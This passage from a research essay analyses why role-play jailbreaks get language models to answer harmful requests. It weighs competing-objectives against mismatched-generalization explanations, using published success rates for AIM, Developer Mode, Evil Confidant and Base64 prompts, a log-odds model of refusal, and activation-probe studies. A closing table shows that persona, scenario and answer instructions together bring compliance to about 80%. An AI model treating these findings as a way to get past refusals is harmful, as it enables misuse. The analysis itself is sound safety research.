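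Role-play changed in the opposite direction. The table compares the share of the 32 requests that the two OpenAI models answered under each prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97% | 75% |
| Developer Mode, with a rant | 97% | 50% |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% |
| Rules on style (short words, no punctuation) | 69% | 22% |
| Rules that exclude refusal phrases | 28% | 25% |
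| Prescribed opening that accepts the request | 28% | 22% |
| Base64 request and reply | 3% | 34% |

A rough formula helps in comparing these patterns. Let c be the share of requests in some form that a model can understand and act on, and s the share of those that it refuses. The rate of harmful answers is then

c × (1 − s).

With Base64, c rose from close to zero in GPT-3.5 Turbo to nearly one in GPT-4, so the rate of harmful answers could rise whatever happened to s. Only three of the 32 replies to the full Base64 attack from GPT-3.5 Turbo were clear (one answer and two refusals), too few to tell whether its safeguards on encoded text were better or worse. With AIM, c was already close to one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 31 of the 32 requests. The rate of harmful answers had almost no room to rise, and it fell when GPT-4 refused more.

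The opposite trends could therefore have a single explanation. An attack could become more effective while the ability it depends on is developing, then less effective once safety training catches up. Role-play may have reached the later stage by 2023. To observe the earlier stage, researchers would have to test models too weak to stay in character. The figures do rule out the simpler idea that a larger model must be easier to jailbreak with role-play because it is better at playing characters.

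But these results can't show that model size caused the fall. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so the two models differed in safety training as well as ability. The size of the fall is also uncertain. AIM succeeded against GPT-4 on 86% of a larger set of 317 requests, but Wei and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5 Turbo on that set.

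The popular role-play prompts became less effective against GPT-4, but the prescribed opening and the rules against refusal phrases worked almost as well as before. If GPT-4's safety training had given harmlessness more weight everywhere, as the competing-objectives account might suggest, all the plain-language attacks should have become less effective. The uneven result slightly favors coverage, because OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 against the jailbreaks that users were sharing and missed the others. The rules on style fit this explanation less well, because they involve no character and were not one of the popular prompts, yet their success rate still fell by two-thirds.

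### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

A prompt that jailbreaks one model often jailbreaks others, which researchers call transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when this happens. They concluded that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in the models' representations (the internal patterns of activity that encode a prompt), not merely because safety training fails to generalize.

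The study tested 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 attacks, including AIM, Evil Confidant and Base64, to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. Each model replied to each prompt ten times, and a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is measured by the highest.

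To compare representations, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded its activations about 80% of the way through its layers. For each instruction they found the 100 others with the closest activations. If G is the set of all these neighbor links in one model and G′ the set in another, the similarity of the two models is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

A value of 1 means that the models agree completely about which instructions are most alike.

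They then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models and for some dissimilar pairs. In a seminar talk, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, which make 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

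Mismatched generalization could produce the same pattern. Models from one family tend to have similar representations and probably learned to refuse from similar data, so they would probably have many of the same gaps. More fundamentally, a flaw in the representations may be the reason safety training fails to generalize, rather than a separate cause. Training a model to refuse one prompt changes its behavior on other prompts to the extent that it represents them similarly.

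A listener at the talk raised the related objection that Llama would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training but respond very differently to harmful requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, so a correlation with it is a stronger result. That is a fair defense of the measure as a predictor, but it doesn't show that representations cause the failures. All 20 models were chat models, so the study did not include a pair like the listener's.

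Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more similar by training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 of the student's own refusals of plain harmful requests. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, the prompts that worked well on the student became better at jailbreaking the teacher, although the student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request. This transfer would be surprising if each jailbreak depended on an accidental gap in one model's safety data.

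But the account doesn't require such accidents, and the training mixture in this experiment resembles the mismatch it describes. The student learned to follow a wide range of harmless instructions the way the teacher does, but the refusals in its training data all answered plain requests rather than jailbreaks. It may have become vulnerable wherever its newly copied abilities went beyond those refusals. Repeating the experiment with refusals of role-play and other jailbreaks in the mixture would help test this. If the same prompts still worked on the student and carried over to the teacher, missing coverage would be a much less plausible explanation. The existing results also come from a single training setting for each of the three pairs.

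Similar representations may not be necessary for transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, for a simple case, that two networks can produce the same outputs from the same inputs using different internal representations. In that case, an attack on the input transfers between the networks, but an attack on the internal activations does not. A role-play jailbreak is an attack on the input, so it could transfer between two models that respond to text in similar ways even if their representations differ. This might explain the high transfer between the dissimilar pairs.

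*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than ciphers do. It suggests that persona-style jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of individual models. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, pools all 33 attacks and does not make this comparison. The comparison is hard to interpret for role-play in particular, because the persona category seems broad. In his talk, Angell counted prompts that appeal to authority or claim an educational purpose as persona-based.

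The difference between personas and ciphers could also come from c, the share of requests a model can understand. Nearly every chat model can play a character, but a cipher works only on models that can read it. Angell gave an example in which a model misunderstood a request with the vowels removed and gave a useless answer. Papernotes' *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, an unofficial summary of the paper, reports that larger models were less susceptible to ciphers. If that is right, c can't be the full explanation, because larger models should read ciphers better. The finding would instead suggest that safety training had begun to catch up with encoded text, as it had with the popular role-play prompts of 2023.

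Experiments on models' activations give more direct evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common. The post *jailbreak steering generalization* describes subtracting a model's activations on the plain version of a request from its activations on the jailbreak version, then averaging the difference over many requests. These vectors formed clusters, such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style. Steering the model with a vector from one cluster helped prevent jailbreaks from the others, which one wouldn't expect if each kind exploited a different weakness. However, the vectors may share only the final effect of every successful jailbreak, which is that the model doesn't refuse. Steering that restores refusal could therefore block every kind of jailbreak, even if each works for a different reason.

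## Whether the two accounts can be told apart

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can often explain the same role-play jailbreak equally well after the fact. Researchers still sort attacks into these two types. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, uses essentially the definitions Wei and colleagues gave in 2023. If the two types reflect a real difference in cause, researchers should be able to agree on which type an attack belongs to and say what result would prove that classification wrong.

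### Where the literature puts role-play

Most papers classify role-play jailbreaks under competing objectives. *Goal-Conditioned DPO* (Maeng, Lee and colleagues, NAACL 2025) classifies AIM and DAN as "misaligned instructions", its term for a conflict between following instructions and safety training, on the grounds that the model prioritizes the role-play instructions.

*From LLMs to MLLMs*, a survey by Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), also classes role-play under competing objectives, but for a different reason. It describes role-play as "context virtualization", in which a scene leads the model to treat harmful content as acceptable. That is an odd basis for calling it a conflict, because if the model treats the content as acceptable within the story, its safety training no longer conflicts with following the story.

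The agreement about DAN is also weak evidence, because both papers take their two categories from Wei and colleagues, who had already classified DAN. Wang and colleagues sometimes put other prompts in the opposite category from Wei and colleagues. Wei and colleagues used mismatched generalization to explain jailbreaks that ask for an encyclopedia article and jailbreaks that hide a harmful request among unrelated writing tasks. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists both under competing objectives.

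*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* tries to separate the two accounts by training data. It attributes a jailbreak to competing objectives when the prompt falls in the region where helpful and harmful examples in the safety data overlap, and to mismatched generalization when it falls in the region covered by the pretraining data but not by the safety data. By this definition, DAN belongs under competing objectives only if the developer trained on prompts like it, which will vary from model to model. The taxonomy nevertheless classifies DAN and automatically written personas as competing objectives for models in general. It also has a third category, lack of robustness, for harmful regions with too few training examples. A character that appears only once or twice in the safety data would fit that category just as well.

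Under the same taxonomy, a jailbreak counts as mismatched generalization if the attacker writes the first words of the reply directly into the model's output. Wei and colleagues attributed the standard example, in which the prompt only asks for such an opening, to competing objectives. In both cases the model continues a reply that has already begun to comply.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classifies attacks by how the prompt works and makes no claim about training. It puts role-play under "Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios" and cites an earlier division of role-play into defined personas, such as a criminal, and virtual AIs, such as an unfiltered chatbot. This division is useful for testing causes. Training data contains many examples of how criminals talk, so a short description may be enough to produce a criminal persona, whereas an invented AI like DAN depends much more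 on the instructions in the prompt.

### Whether an unresolved conflict is a gap in coverage

The two explanations may overlap by definition. If staying in character and refusing pull a model in opposite directions, a developer could resolve the conflict by training on many harmful requests within role-play and rewarding refusal every time. If the conflict persists, one could say that safety training never covered such prompts.

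Shida and colleagues give appeals to an educational or research purpose as examples of competing objectives. But they attribute the success of combined attacks to mismatched generalization, arguing that safety training doesn't generalize to the combinations.

The mismatched-generalization account also relies on part of the competing-objectives account. When safety training doesn't reach a prompt, the model will give a harmful answer only if something else in it makes answering likely, even if no active safety training opposes that answer. Usually that is instruction tuning, one of the two sources of pressure in the competing-objectives account.

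The two explanations still predict different results if safety training does cover the prompt. If mismatched generalization is the whole problem, rewarding refusal in role-play as strongly as for direct requests should restore refusals. If competing objectives are the problem, the model may already have learned to favor refusal that strongly and still answer, because it favors staying in character even more. A simplified model of reinforcement learning makes this difference exact.

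### The log-odds of refusing

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, start from training that maximizes a reward r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which is the InstructGPT objective without its pretraining term. For a prompt x, the best possible model under this objective gives a reply y the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

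Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore scales the reference model's probability for each reply up or down according to the reward.

Now suppose that every reply either refuses or complies, that all refusals of this prompt earn the reward r_R, and that all complying replies earn r_C. Adding up the probabilities of all the refusals gives

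P(refuse) = P_ref(refuse) · exp( r_R / β ) / Z(x),

and the same sum over complying replies gives P(comply) with r_C in place of r_R. Dividing one by the other removes Z(x). Taking logarithms then gives

log-odds of refusing = reference model's log-odds + (r_R − r_C) / β.

The last term is the reward gap between refusing and complying, divided by the weight of the penalty. It measures how strongly training pushed the model toward refusal on this prompt, while the reference model's log-odds measure where the model started. In a conflict, role-play lowers the starting log-odds and leaves the last term unchanged, whereas in a coverage gap the last term falls to zero.

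The table gives an illustration. Its numbers are invented and don't come from any model.

| Case | Reference odds of refusing | Reward gap / β | Log-odds after training | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1:1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Role-play, conflict | 1:1000 | 4.6 | −2.3 | 9% |
| Role-play, coverage gap | 1:10 | 0 | −2.3 | 9% |
| Role-play, coverage gap repaired | 1:10 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 91% |

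Before any repair, the refusal rate is 9% in both role-play cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Restoring the gap to 4.6 raises the rate to 91% in the coverage case but has no effect in the conflict case, where the gap is already 4.6. To reach 91% in the conflict case, the developer would have to double the gap to 9.2 or change the reference model so that it refuses more often in character.

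The example also shows that a real jailbreak can have more than one cause. Moving from the direct request to role-play lowers the log-odds of refusal by 6.9 in both cases. In the conflict case, the whole drop comes from the reference model. In the coverage case, 4.6 comes from the missing reward gap and 2.3 from the reference model, which is less likely to refuse in character in this case too. Estimating how much of the drop each cause accounts for may therefore be more useful than asking which one is responsible.

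*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found a comparable situation in models made harmful by changes to their weights. The models complied in similar ways but responded differently to the same repair, which restored an activation direction associated with refusal. The repair worked well on models whose weights had been edited to remove this direction ("abliteration"), partly on models made harmful by reinforcement learning, and hardly at all on those made harmful by supervised fine-tuning. This supports the idea that repairs can distinguish causes that behavior alone can't, although the study wasn't about prompts.

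### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real training does not, and that nothing else in the objective affects the prompt. It treats all refusals as equally good and all harmful answers as equally bad, although a reward model may well score a villain who refuses with some style higher than a stock apology. It also omits replies that are neither refusals nor harmful answers, such as a burglar's speech with no usable advice about locks.

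A more serious problem is that the optimum applies to prompts in the training set, whereas a coverage gap concerns prompts outside it. Xie and colleagues offer a way around this. For any model fine-tuned from a known reference model, they define the implicit reward of a reply as

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

i.e., how much more likely fine-tuning made that reply. The implicit reward of a harmless reply minus that of a harmful one is the implicit gap, which they call ReGap. It corresponds to the reward gap divided by β. A gap near or below zero means that fine-tuning did not favor the harmless reply on that prompt, whatever its developers intended.

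Researchers could measure both terms with an open model such as OLMo 3, whose checkpoints are public. They could ask the question about locks directly and through the burglar role-play, before and after safety training, and see which term accounts for the fall in refusals. Xie and colleagues compare one harmless reply with one harmful reply, so researchers would need to sample many replies to estimate the overall odds of refusal. The formula is true of any fine-tuned model because of how the implicit gap is defined, so only the sizes of the terms would be evidence.

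Even this measurement wouldn't always separate the explanations. If the implicit gap on the burglar prompt is zero, safety training may not have covered the prompt, but Xie and colleagues also mention noisy human preferences, which can make the reward wrong on prompts that training did include. The conflict could also lie within the reward. The reward model might add 3 points to refusal because the request is harmful and 3 points to compliance because the user asked for a character, and the gap would again be zero. Researchers would need separate scores for safety and for playing the character to detect this.

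Whatever causes the jailbreak, changing the reference distribution can also help. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept (the content requested) and a query (the wording of the request). One of their example queries places the conversation in an imaginary world without ethical limits. Their modified training method, E-RLHF, changes the reference distribution in the penalty but not the reward. They report better results than ordinary RLHF on two collections of harmful requests, with no loss on a test of general ability.

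A successful fix identifies the cause only if the other explanation predicts that it would fail. Raising the reference log-odds doesn't meet this condition, even though the conflict appears in the reference term of the formula, because adding 4.6 would raise refusals from 9% to 91% in the coverage case too.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what should happen under each account when one factor changes and the rest stay the same. The predictions about scale come from Wei and colleagues, and the others are inferences from the two definitions.

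| What changes | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: a larger model with the same safety training | Jailbreaks persist, because the goals still conflict | Jailbreaks may increase, as the model gains abilities that safety training doesn't cover |
| Novelty: a character less like those in the safety data | No change, if the model plays both characters equally well | More harmful answers |
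| Density: more and stricter instructions for playing the character | More harmful answers | No change, unless the prompt also becomes less familiar |
| Harmless role-play: a prompt that keeps the model in character more reliably | More harmful answers | No change, once the model can play the character at all |
| Training: refusals of some role-play jailbreaks added to the data | Fewer harmful answers if refusal gains priority, possibly with worse harmless role-play | Fewer harmful answers from similar characters, with little effect on harmless role-play |

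Scale is the least useful of these in practice, because developers rarely enlarge a model without also changing its safety training. The prediction for competing objectives is also less definite than it looks, because a larger model may follow instructions more faithfully, which would strengthen the pull toward staying in character.

Testing novel characters is a better approach, but they have to be novel relative to the safety data. The model might play a character badly if it was also missing from pretraining, and a fall in harmful answers would then be weak evidence about safety training. Researchers could avoid this by first checking how well the model plays each character on harmless requests.

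A test that varies the number of rules in a role-play prompt also needs a control, because a long list of rules differs from ordinary safety examples in its format as well as in how strongly it presses the model to comply. One version of the prompt could give the burglar character ten rules that forbid him to turn his apprentice away, and another could give him ten rules of the same length that allow it. Both prompts would be about equally unfamiliar to the model. If only the rules against refusing produce harmful answers, the explanation is competing objectives.

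Training on examples is the most common intervention developers use, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Supervised refusals of role-play jailbreaks change the starting point for reinforcement learning, and rewarding refusal in role-play changes the gap. Either method could reduce jailbreaks, whichever explanation is correct. It is more informative to test whether the improvement extends to characters left out of training and how the training affects harmless stories.

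*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how both explanations can arise from one experiment. It studies harmful prompts that break off partway, which the model is inclined to complete. After safety tuning on three kinds of incomplete prompt, the model became more vulnerable to most of the kinds left out of the tuning. The paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns, which is mismatched generalization. But the tuning also reduced jailbreaks more on complete prompts than on the incomplete ones it was meant for. The paper attributes this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and continuing a text coherently. In terms of the formula, tuning may have raised the odds of refusal on both complete and incomplete prompts, but those odds started much lower on the incomplete ones.

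### Three hard cases

Some characters are a harder test of the two explanations than the old burglar, because he is both a plausible teacher of lock-picking and a fairly ordinary villain.

The first case is a new character with no rules attached. The user invents a lighthouse keeper, describes him in one line and asks him how to pick a lock. There is very little reason to expect competing objectives here, because the prompt doesn't forbid refusing and the keeper could easily say that he knows nothing about locks. If the model refuses the plain question but answers as the keeper, mismatched generalization is the better explanation. A refusal in both cases would be less informative. It fits competing objectives, but it could also fit mismatched generalization, since a prompt with one line of description may be close enough to an ordinary question for safety training to cover it.

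A famous jailbreak character with strong rules, such as DAN, has the opposite combination. Its instructions push hard toward compliance, but developers have had years to train against it. Competing objectives alone predicts that DAN should still work, while mismatched generalization predicts that it should fail. The evidence mostly favors mismatched generalization. ChatGPT resisted most shared jailbreak prompts by November 2023, and GPT-4 refused every request put to Evil Confidant. But competing objectives could also account for these results if training gave refusal priority in these cases.

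That reply fits less well with Shen and colleagues' finding that slight rewording made known jailbreak prompts much more successful. Rewording should leave the character and his rules largely as they were, so the pull toward compliance should hardly change. But poor coverage explains only why the defense failed against reworded prompts, not why such prompts worked before anyone had trained against them. A conflict between objectives may have been the original cause.

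A virtuous character is probably the most useful case for telling the two accounts apart. Suppose the user replaces the burglar with a scrupulous locksmith known for turning away strangers who ask suspicious questions. The character's most likely response is now a refusal, so the competing-objectives account predicts that this prompt will be at least as safe as the direct question. The mismatched-generalization account predicts that the locksmith will weaken refusals about as much as the burglar does, if safety training fails because the combination of a fictional scene and a harmful request is unfamiliar.

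Some indirect evidence comes from work on toxic language, which is a different outcome from harmful compliance. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which negative personas made models much more toxic, while prompting them with positive personas gave only limited protection. Competing objectives could produce this asymmetry even if good and bad characters shifted the odds of refusal equally, because a model that already behaves well has little room to improve. In the illustration above, changing the reference odds from 1:1 to 1:10 lowers refusals of the direct request from 99% to 91%, while changing them to 10:1 raises refusals only to 99.9%.

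The role-play wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues tested are more relevant, because they worked with respectable settings such as academic threat analysis. A jailbreak therefore doesn't need a villain. But a threat analyst has a professional reason to describe an attack, so a refusal would be out of character. The locksmith would be a better test because he has a reason to refuse. If models taught lock-picking in his voice, that would be very hard to explain by competing objectives.

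### Building each cause separately

Most of these tests require knowing what the safety data contained. For *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made all the data themselves. They trained small transformers (the type of network used in language models) with about three million parameters on strings of symbols. Each input contained two task symbols and a passage of 15 to 25 symbols generated by an artificial grammar. Each task symbol stood for a rule that replaces every symbol in the passage with another. The correct output was the passage after both replacements.

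Whether an input was safe depended on the combination of task and passage. The researchers had in mind requests like designing a bomb, which is harmful, although designing a bicycle or asking a history question about a bomb is harmless. They divided branches of the grammar into two groups and specified which tasks were unsafe with each. Safety fine-tuning then taught the model to perform the task as usual on safe inputs and to answer unsafe ones with a "null" symbol, the equivalent of a refusal.

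Jain and colleagues built two attacks to represent competing objectives. One paired a safe task with an unsafe task. The other kept the tasks fixed and drew the passage from a higher branch of the grammar, so that it mixed material from the safe and unsafe groups. For mismatched generalization, they used a task symbol left out of safety fine-tuning, although it did the same thing as a symbol they had included. This resembles translating a harmful request into a language missing from the safety data.

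The table shows how accurately the models carried out the instructions they should have refused. The figures are for the higher of two learning rates. DPO stands for direct preference optimization, and unlearning trains the model away from the unsafe outputs.

| Safety training | Plain unsafe input | Competing objectives, mixed tasks | Competing objectives, mixed passage | Mismatched generalization, omitted task symbol |
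|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |

These are accuracies for individual output symbols and are hard to read as ordinary compliance rates. On plain unsafe inputs, the DPO model also scored 99.6% for producing the null symbol. That figure and the 11.8% can't both be shares of the same output, so they presumably come from different conditions. The comparison between attacks is more useful than the absolute levels.

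Under DPO, the success rates of the two competing-objectives attacks differ by about 66 percentage points, and the higher rate is within about one point of the mismatched-generalization attack's. So a success rate isn't enough to identify the cause, even when researchers built that cause on purpose.

Stronger training separates the attacks in the same way. Raising the learning rate in DPO cut the success of mixed tasks from 56.1% to 31.5%. The other two attacks became slightly more successful, with the mixed passage rising from 93.5% to 97.2% and the omitted task symbol from 93.6% to 96.1%. Unlearning gave the same pattern. If stronger safety training overcomes a conflict but does not close a coverage gap, the mixed passage behaved like a coverage gap, even though it was meant to represent a conflict.

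As Jain and colleagues describe their safety data, each passage came from either the safe or the unsafe group, and both tasks in an input were of the same kind. Safety fine-tuning therefore included no mixed tasks or mixed passages, although pretraining included passages from the whole grammar. This makes the mixed passage a case of mismatched generalization too, by Wei and colleagues' definition, so the experiment didn't fully separate the two causes. Separating them would have required mixed inputs in the safety data, with the null symbol as the correct answer.

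The researchers also measured whether the models' activations for each input were closer to the average for safe inputs or the average for unsafe ones. Successful attacks of both kinds produced activations much like those of safe inputs, and the weight changes from safety training had little effect on those activations. The resemblance depended on how well an attack worked, not on which cause it was supposed to represent, and was greatest for the two strongest attacks, the mixed passage and the omitted task symbol.

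This fits mismatched generalization more easily than a conflict in which the model detects the danger but another objective outweighs safety. But the analysis included only successful attacks, and a model may look as if it is handling a safe input simply because it is about to carry out the instruction. The experiment also used strings of symbols, with no role-play or anything resembling a character. The researchers repeated some of their other analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models and found that safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters there too, which makes the general mechanism more plausible in real language models.

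### Whether different attacks share internal features

If jailbreaks have two distinct causes, attacks with the same cause might leave similar traces inside a model. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such traces in five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, including AIM, Developer Mode and prescribed openings. The most effective method was AIM on Ministral 8B, a version of Developer Mode on Llama 3.1 8B, a prescribed opening on Qwen 2.5 7B, and a request for an encyclopedia article on Gemma 7B.

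Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, were trained for each model to predict whether an attack would succeed. They used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new examples of the types of attack seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for the other two.

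Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Only Ministral, which the researchers describe as a model without safety fine-tuning, gave consistently better results. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, so no single internal signal marks a successful jailbreak.

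*Understanding Jailbreak Success* provides evidence to the contrary. Most types of jailbreak changed a model's activations, on average, in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mainly between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). As in the steering experiments on personas and fictional settings, a vector derived from one type of attack also helped against others.

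These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Attacks could push a model in a partly shared direction even if the features that determine success vary from attack to attack. A probe may also have learned to identify each attack in its training data and how often it works, which would not help it predict the success of a new attack. The failure to transfer would then make the mechanisms look more different than they are.

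Neither study directly tests the distinction between competing objectives and mismatched generalization. When Kirch and colleagues left out one attack, the other nine could still include attacks of both kinds. For a better test, researchers could train one set of probes only on attacks that clearly involve a conflict, such as prescribed openings and rules against refusal phrases, and another set only on ciphers and rare languages. They could then apply both sets to role-play prompts and see which predicted jailbreak success more accurately.

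## Whether the model still recognizes the harmful request

Mismatched generalization could mean either of two failures. In a recognition gap, the role-play hides the harm, so the model processes the burglar's lesson as an ordinary story and nothing in the prompt triggers a refusal. In a link gap, the model still recognizes that the request is harmful, but safety training never trained it to refuse such requests inside a role-play.

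If the model still recognizes the harm, a developer could build a monitor that detects this recognition in the model's activations and blocks the reply. With a recognition gap, the monitor would have no signal to detect. Evidence that the model recognizes the harm counts against a recognition gap, but it can't distinguish a link gap from competing objectives, because both require that recognition.

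"Recognition" here means only that the model's activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests, or that the reasoning it writes before answering refers to the risk.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compared their activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last fixed token before the model's reply. At the end of the message, activations for harmful requests that a model wrongly answered still resembled those for harmful requests it refused. Just before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the end of the message therefore mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those just before the reply mostly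 reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

This may also explain why successful attacks on Jain and colleagues' small artificial models looked like safe inputs. A measure that detects the model's decision to answer would give that result even if the model still recognized the input as harmful.

Resemblance alone doesn't show that a signal represents harm, so the researchers designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers. They described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which a general push toward refusal would also favor. Adding the harm signal to the activations flipped answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal signal generally left them at "No". This difference suggests that the two signals represent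 different things.

The researchers then used the harm signal to classify prompts that had jailbroken each model. The table gives the share still classified as harmful.

| Successful jailbreaks | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates wrapped around the request | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Optimized strings of tokens added to the request | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

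Templates are the closest of the three jailbreak types to role-play. In both Llama models, the harmfulness signal was present for every template jailbreak, yet the models answered, so a failure to recognize harm can't explain those cases. In Qwen2, the signal missed nearly half of the template jailbreaks, so a failure to recognize harm may explain some of them. In all three models, the signal fairly often missed harmful requests that had been persuasively reworded. It correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, which shows that it did not mark everything as harmful. The percentages depend on a cutoff that the researchers set at zero by default, and they present their work as an existence proof in small models.

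In another experiment, they fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests too, but the harm signal hardly changed. Training can evidently change how a model responds to a harmful request without changing whether it recognizes the harm. This makes it more plausible that safety training connects the harm signal to refusal in some settings but not in others.

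### The two signals during role-play

Chowdhury and colleagues tracked similar signals through their role-play wrappers, using the pairs of harmful and harmless requests described earlier. For a given layer and group of tokens, they averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. The result is a vector that they call the harmful–benign contrast. Let r be the contrast for plain requests and δ the contrast for the same requests inside a wrapper. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

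ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²,

where ⟨δ, r⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors and ‖r‖ is the length of r. A score of 1 means that the wrapper left the contrast at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains along that direction. On the tokens of the request, they call the score harmfulness retention (HR). On the tokens that open the reply, they call it refusal transfer (RT). Both scores describe the model before it has written anything.

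They used only requests that the model refused in plain form, and split them by whether the model still refused them inside the wrapper. The table gives the scores for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, averaged over the wrappers and the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | HR, refusal lost | HR, refusal kept | RT, refusal lost | RT, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
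| Gemma 2 9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.756 | none kept | 0.067 | none kept |

In the three models that still refused some requests, 0.75–0.80 of the contrast remained at the request when a wrapper succeeded. At the start of the reply, only 0.09–0.14 remained, compared with 0.26–0.30 when the model refused. HarmBench, a second set of requests, showed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores.

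HR, which measures how well the model recognizes the harm at the request, was about the same in successful and failed attacks, so it doesn't predict whether the model will refuse. RT, which measures the refusal signal, did differ between them, but the wrappers reduced it by about 60% to 74% even in failed attacks, depending on the model and the set of requests. This suggests that whether the model refuses depends on how much of the refusal signal is left.

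The score equals the length ratio, ‖δ‖/‖r‖, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it can fall because the contrast shrinks or because it changes direction. For Llama's lost refusals, the length ratio and cosine were about 0.99 and 0.81 at the request, and 0.29 and 0.47 at the start of the reply. Shrinkage was the more consistent difference between lost and kept refusals, since the length ratio was lower for lost refusals in all 20 comparisons across wrappers, models and request sets, while the cosine was lower in only 13.

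Part of this result follows from how the models and the scores work. These models read from left to right, so answer instructions placed after the request can't change the activations on the request. The request also has the same words in both versions, so some of the contrast may reflect those words rather than harm. For RT, the contrast at the start of the reply largely reflects the difference between refusing and answering, because on plain prompts the model refuses the harmful requests and usually answers the harmless ones. Any jailbreak that gets both kinds of request answered should reduce this contrast, whatever makes the jailbreak work.

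*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* avoids the first of these problems by measuring the harm signal at the end of the user's message, after all of the jailbreak text. In the Llama models, the signal remained there under most template jailbreaks.

The missing system message is less of a concern because Gemma, which had no system message with either version of the prompt, shows the same pattern as the others, although one model isn't enough to rule out an effect in all four. Some wrappers left few refusals, and Llama kept only 4 of 457 with the academic one. When Chowdhury and colleagues dropped wrappers with fewer than 20 kept refusals and measured both groups against the same reference, the difference in RT remained.

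### Persona, scenario and answer instructions

In a separate experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues tried all eight combinations of persona, scenario and answer instructions under the same system-message policy. They used 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. The table averages results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both sets and all four wrappers.

| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Neither |
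|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Answer instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and answer instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and answer instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

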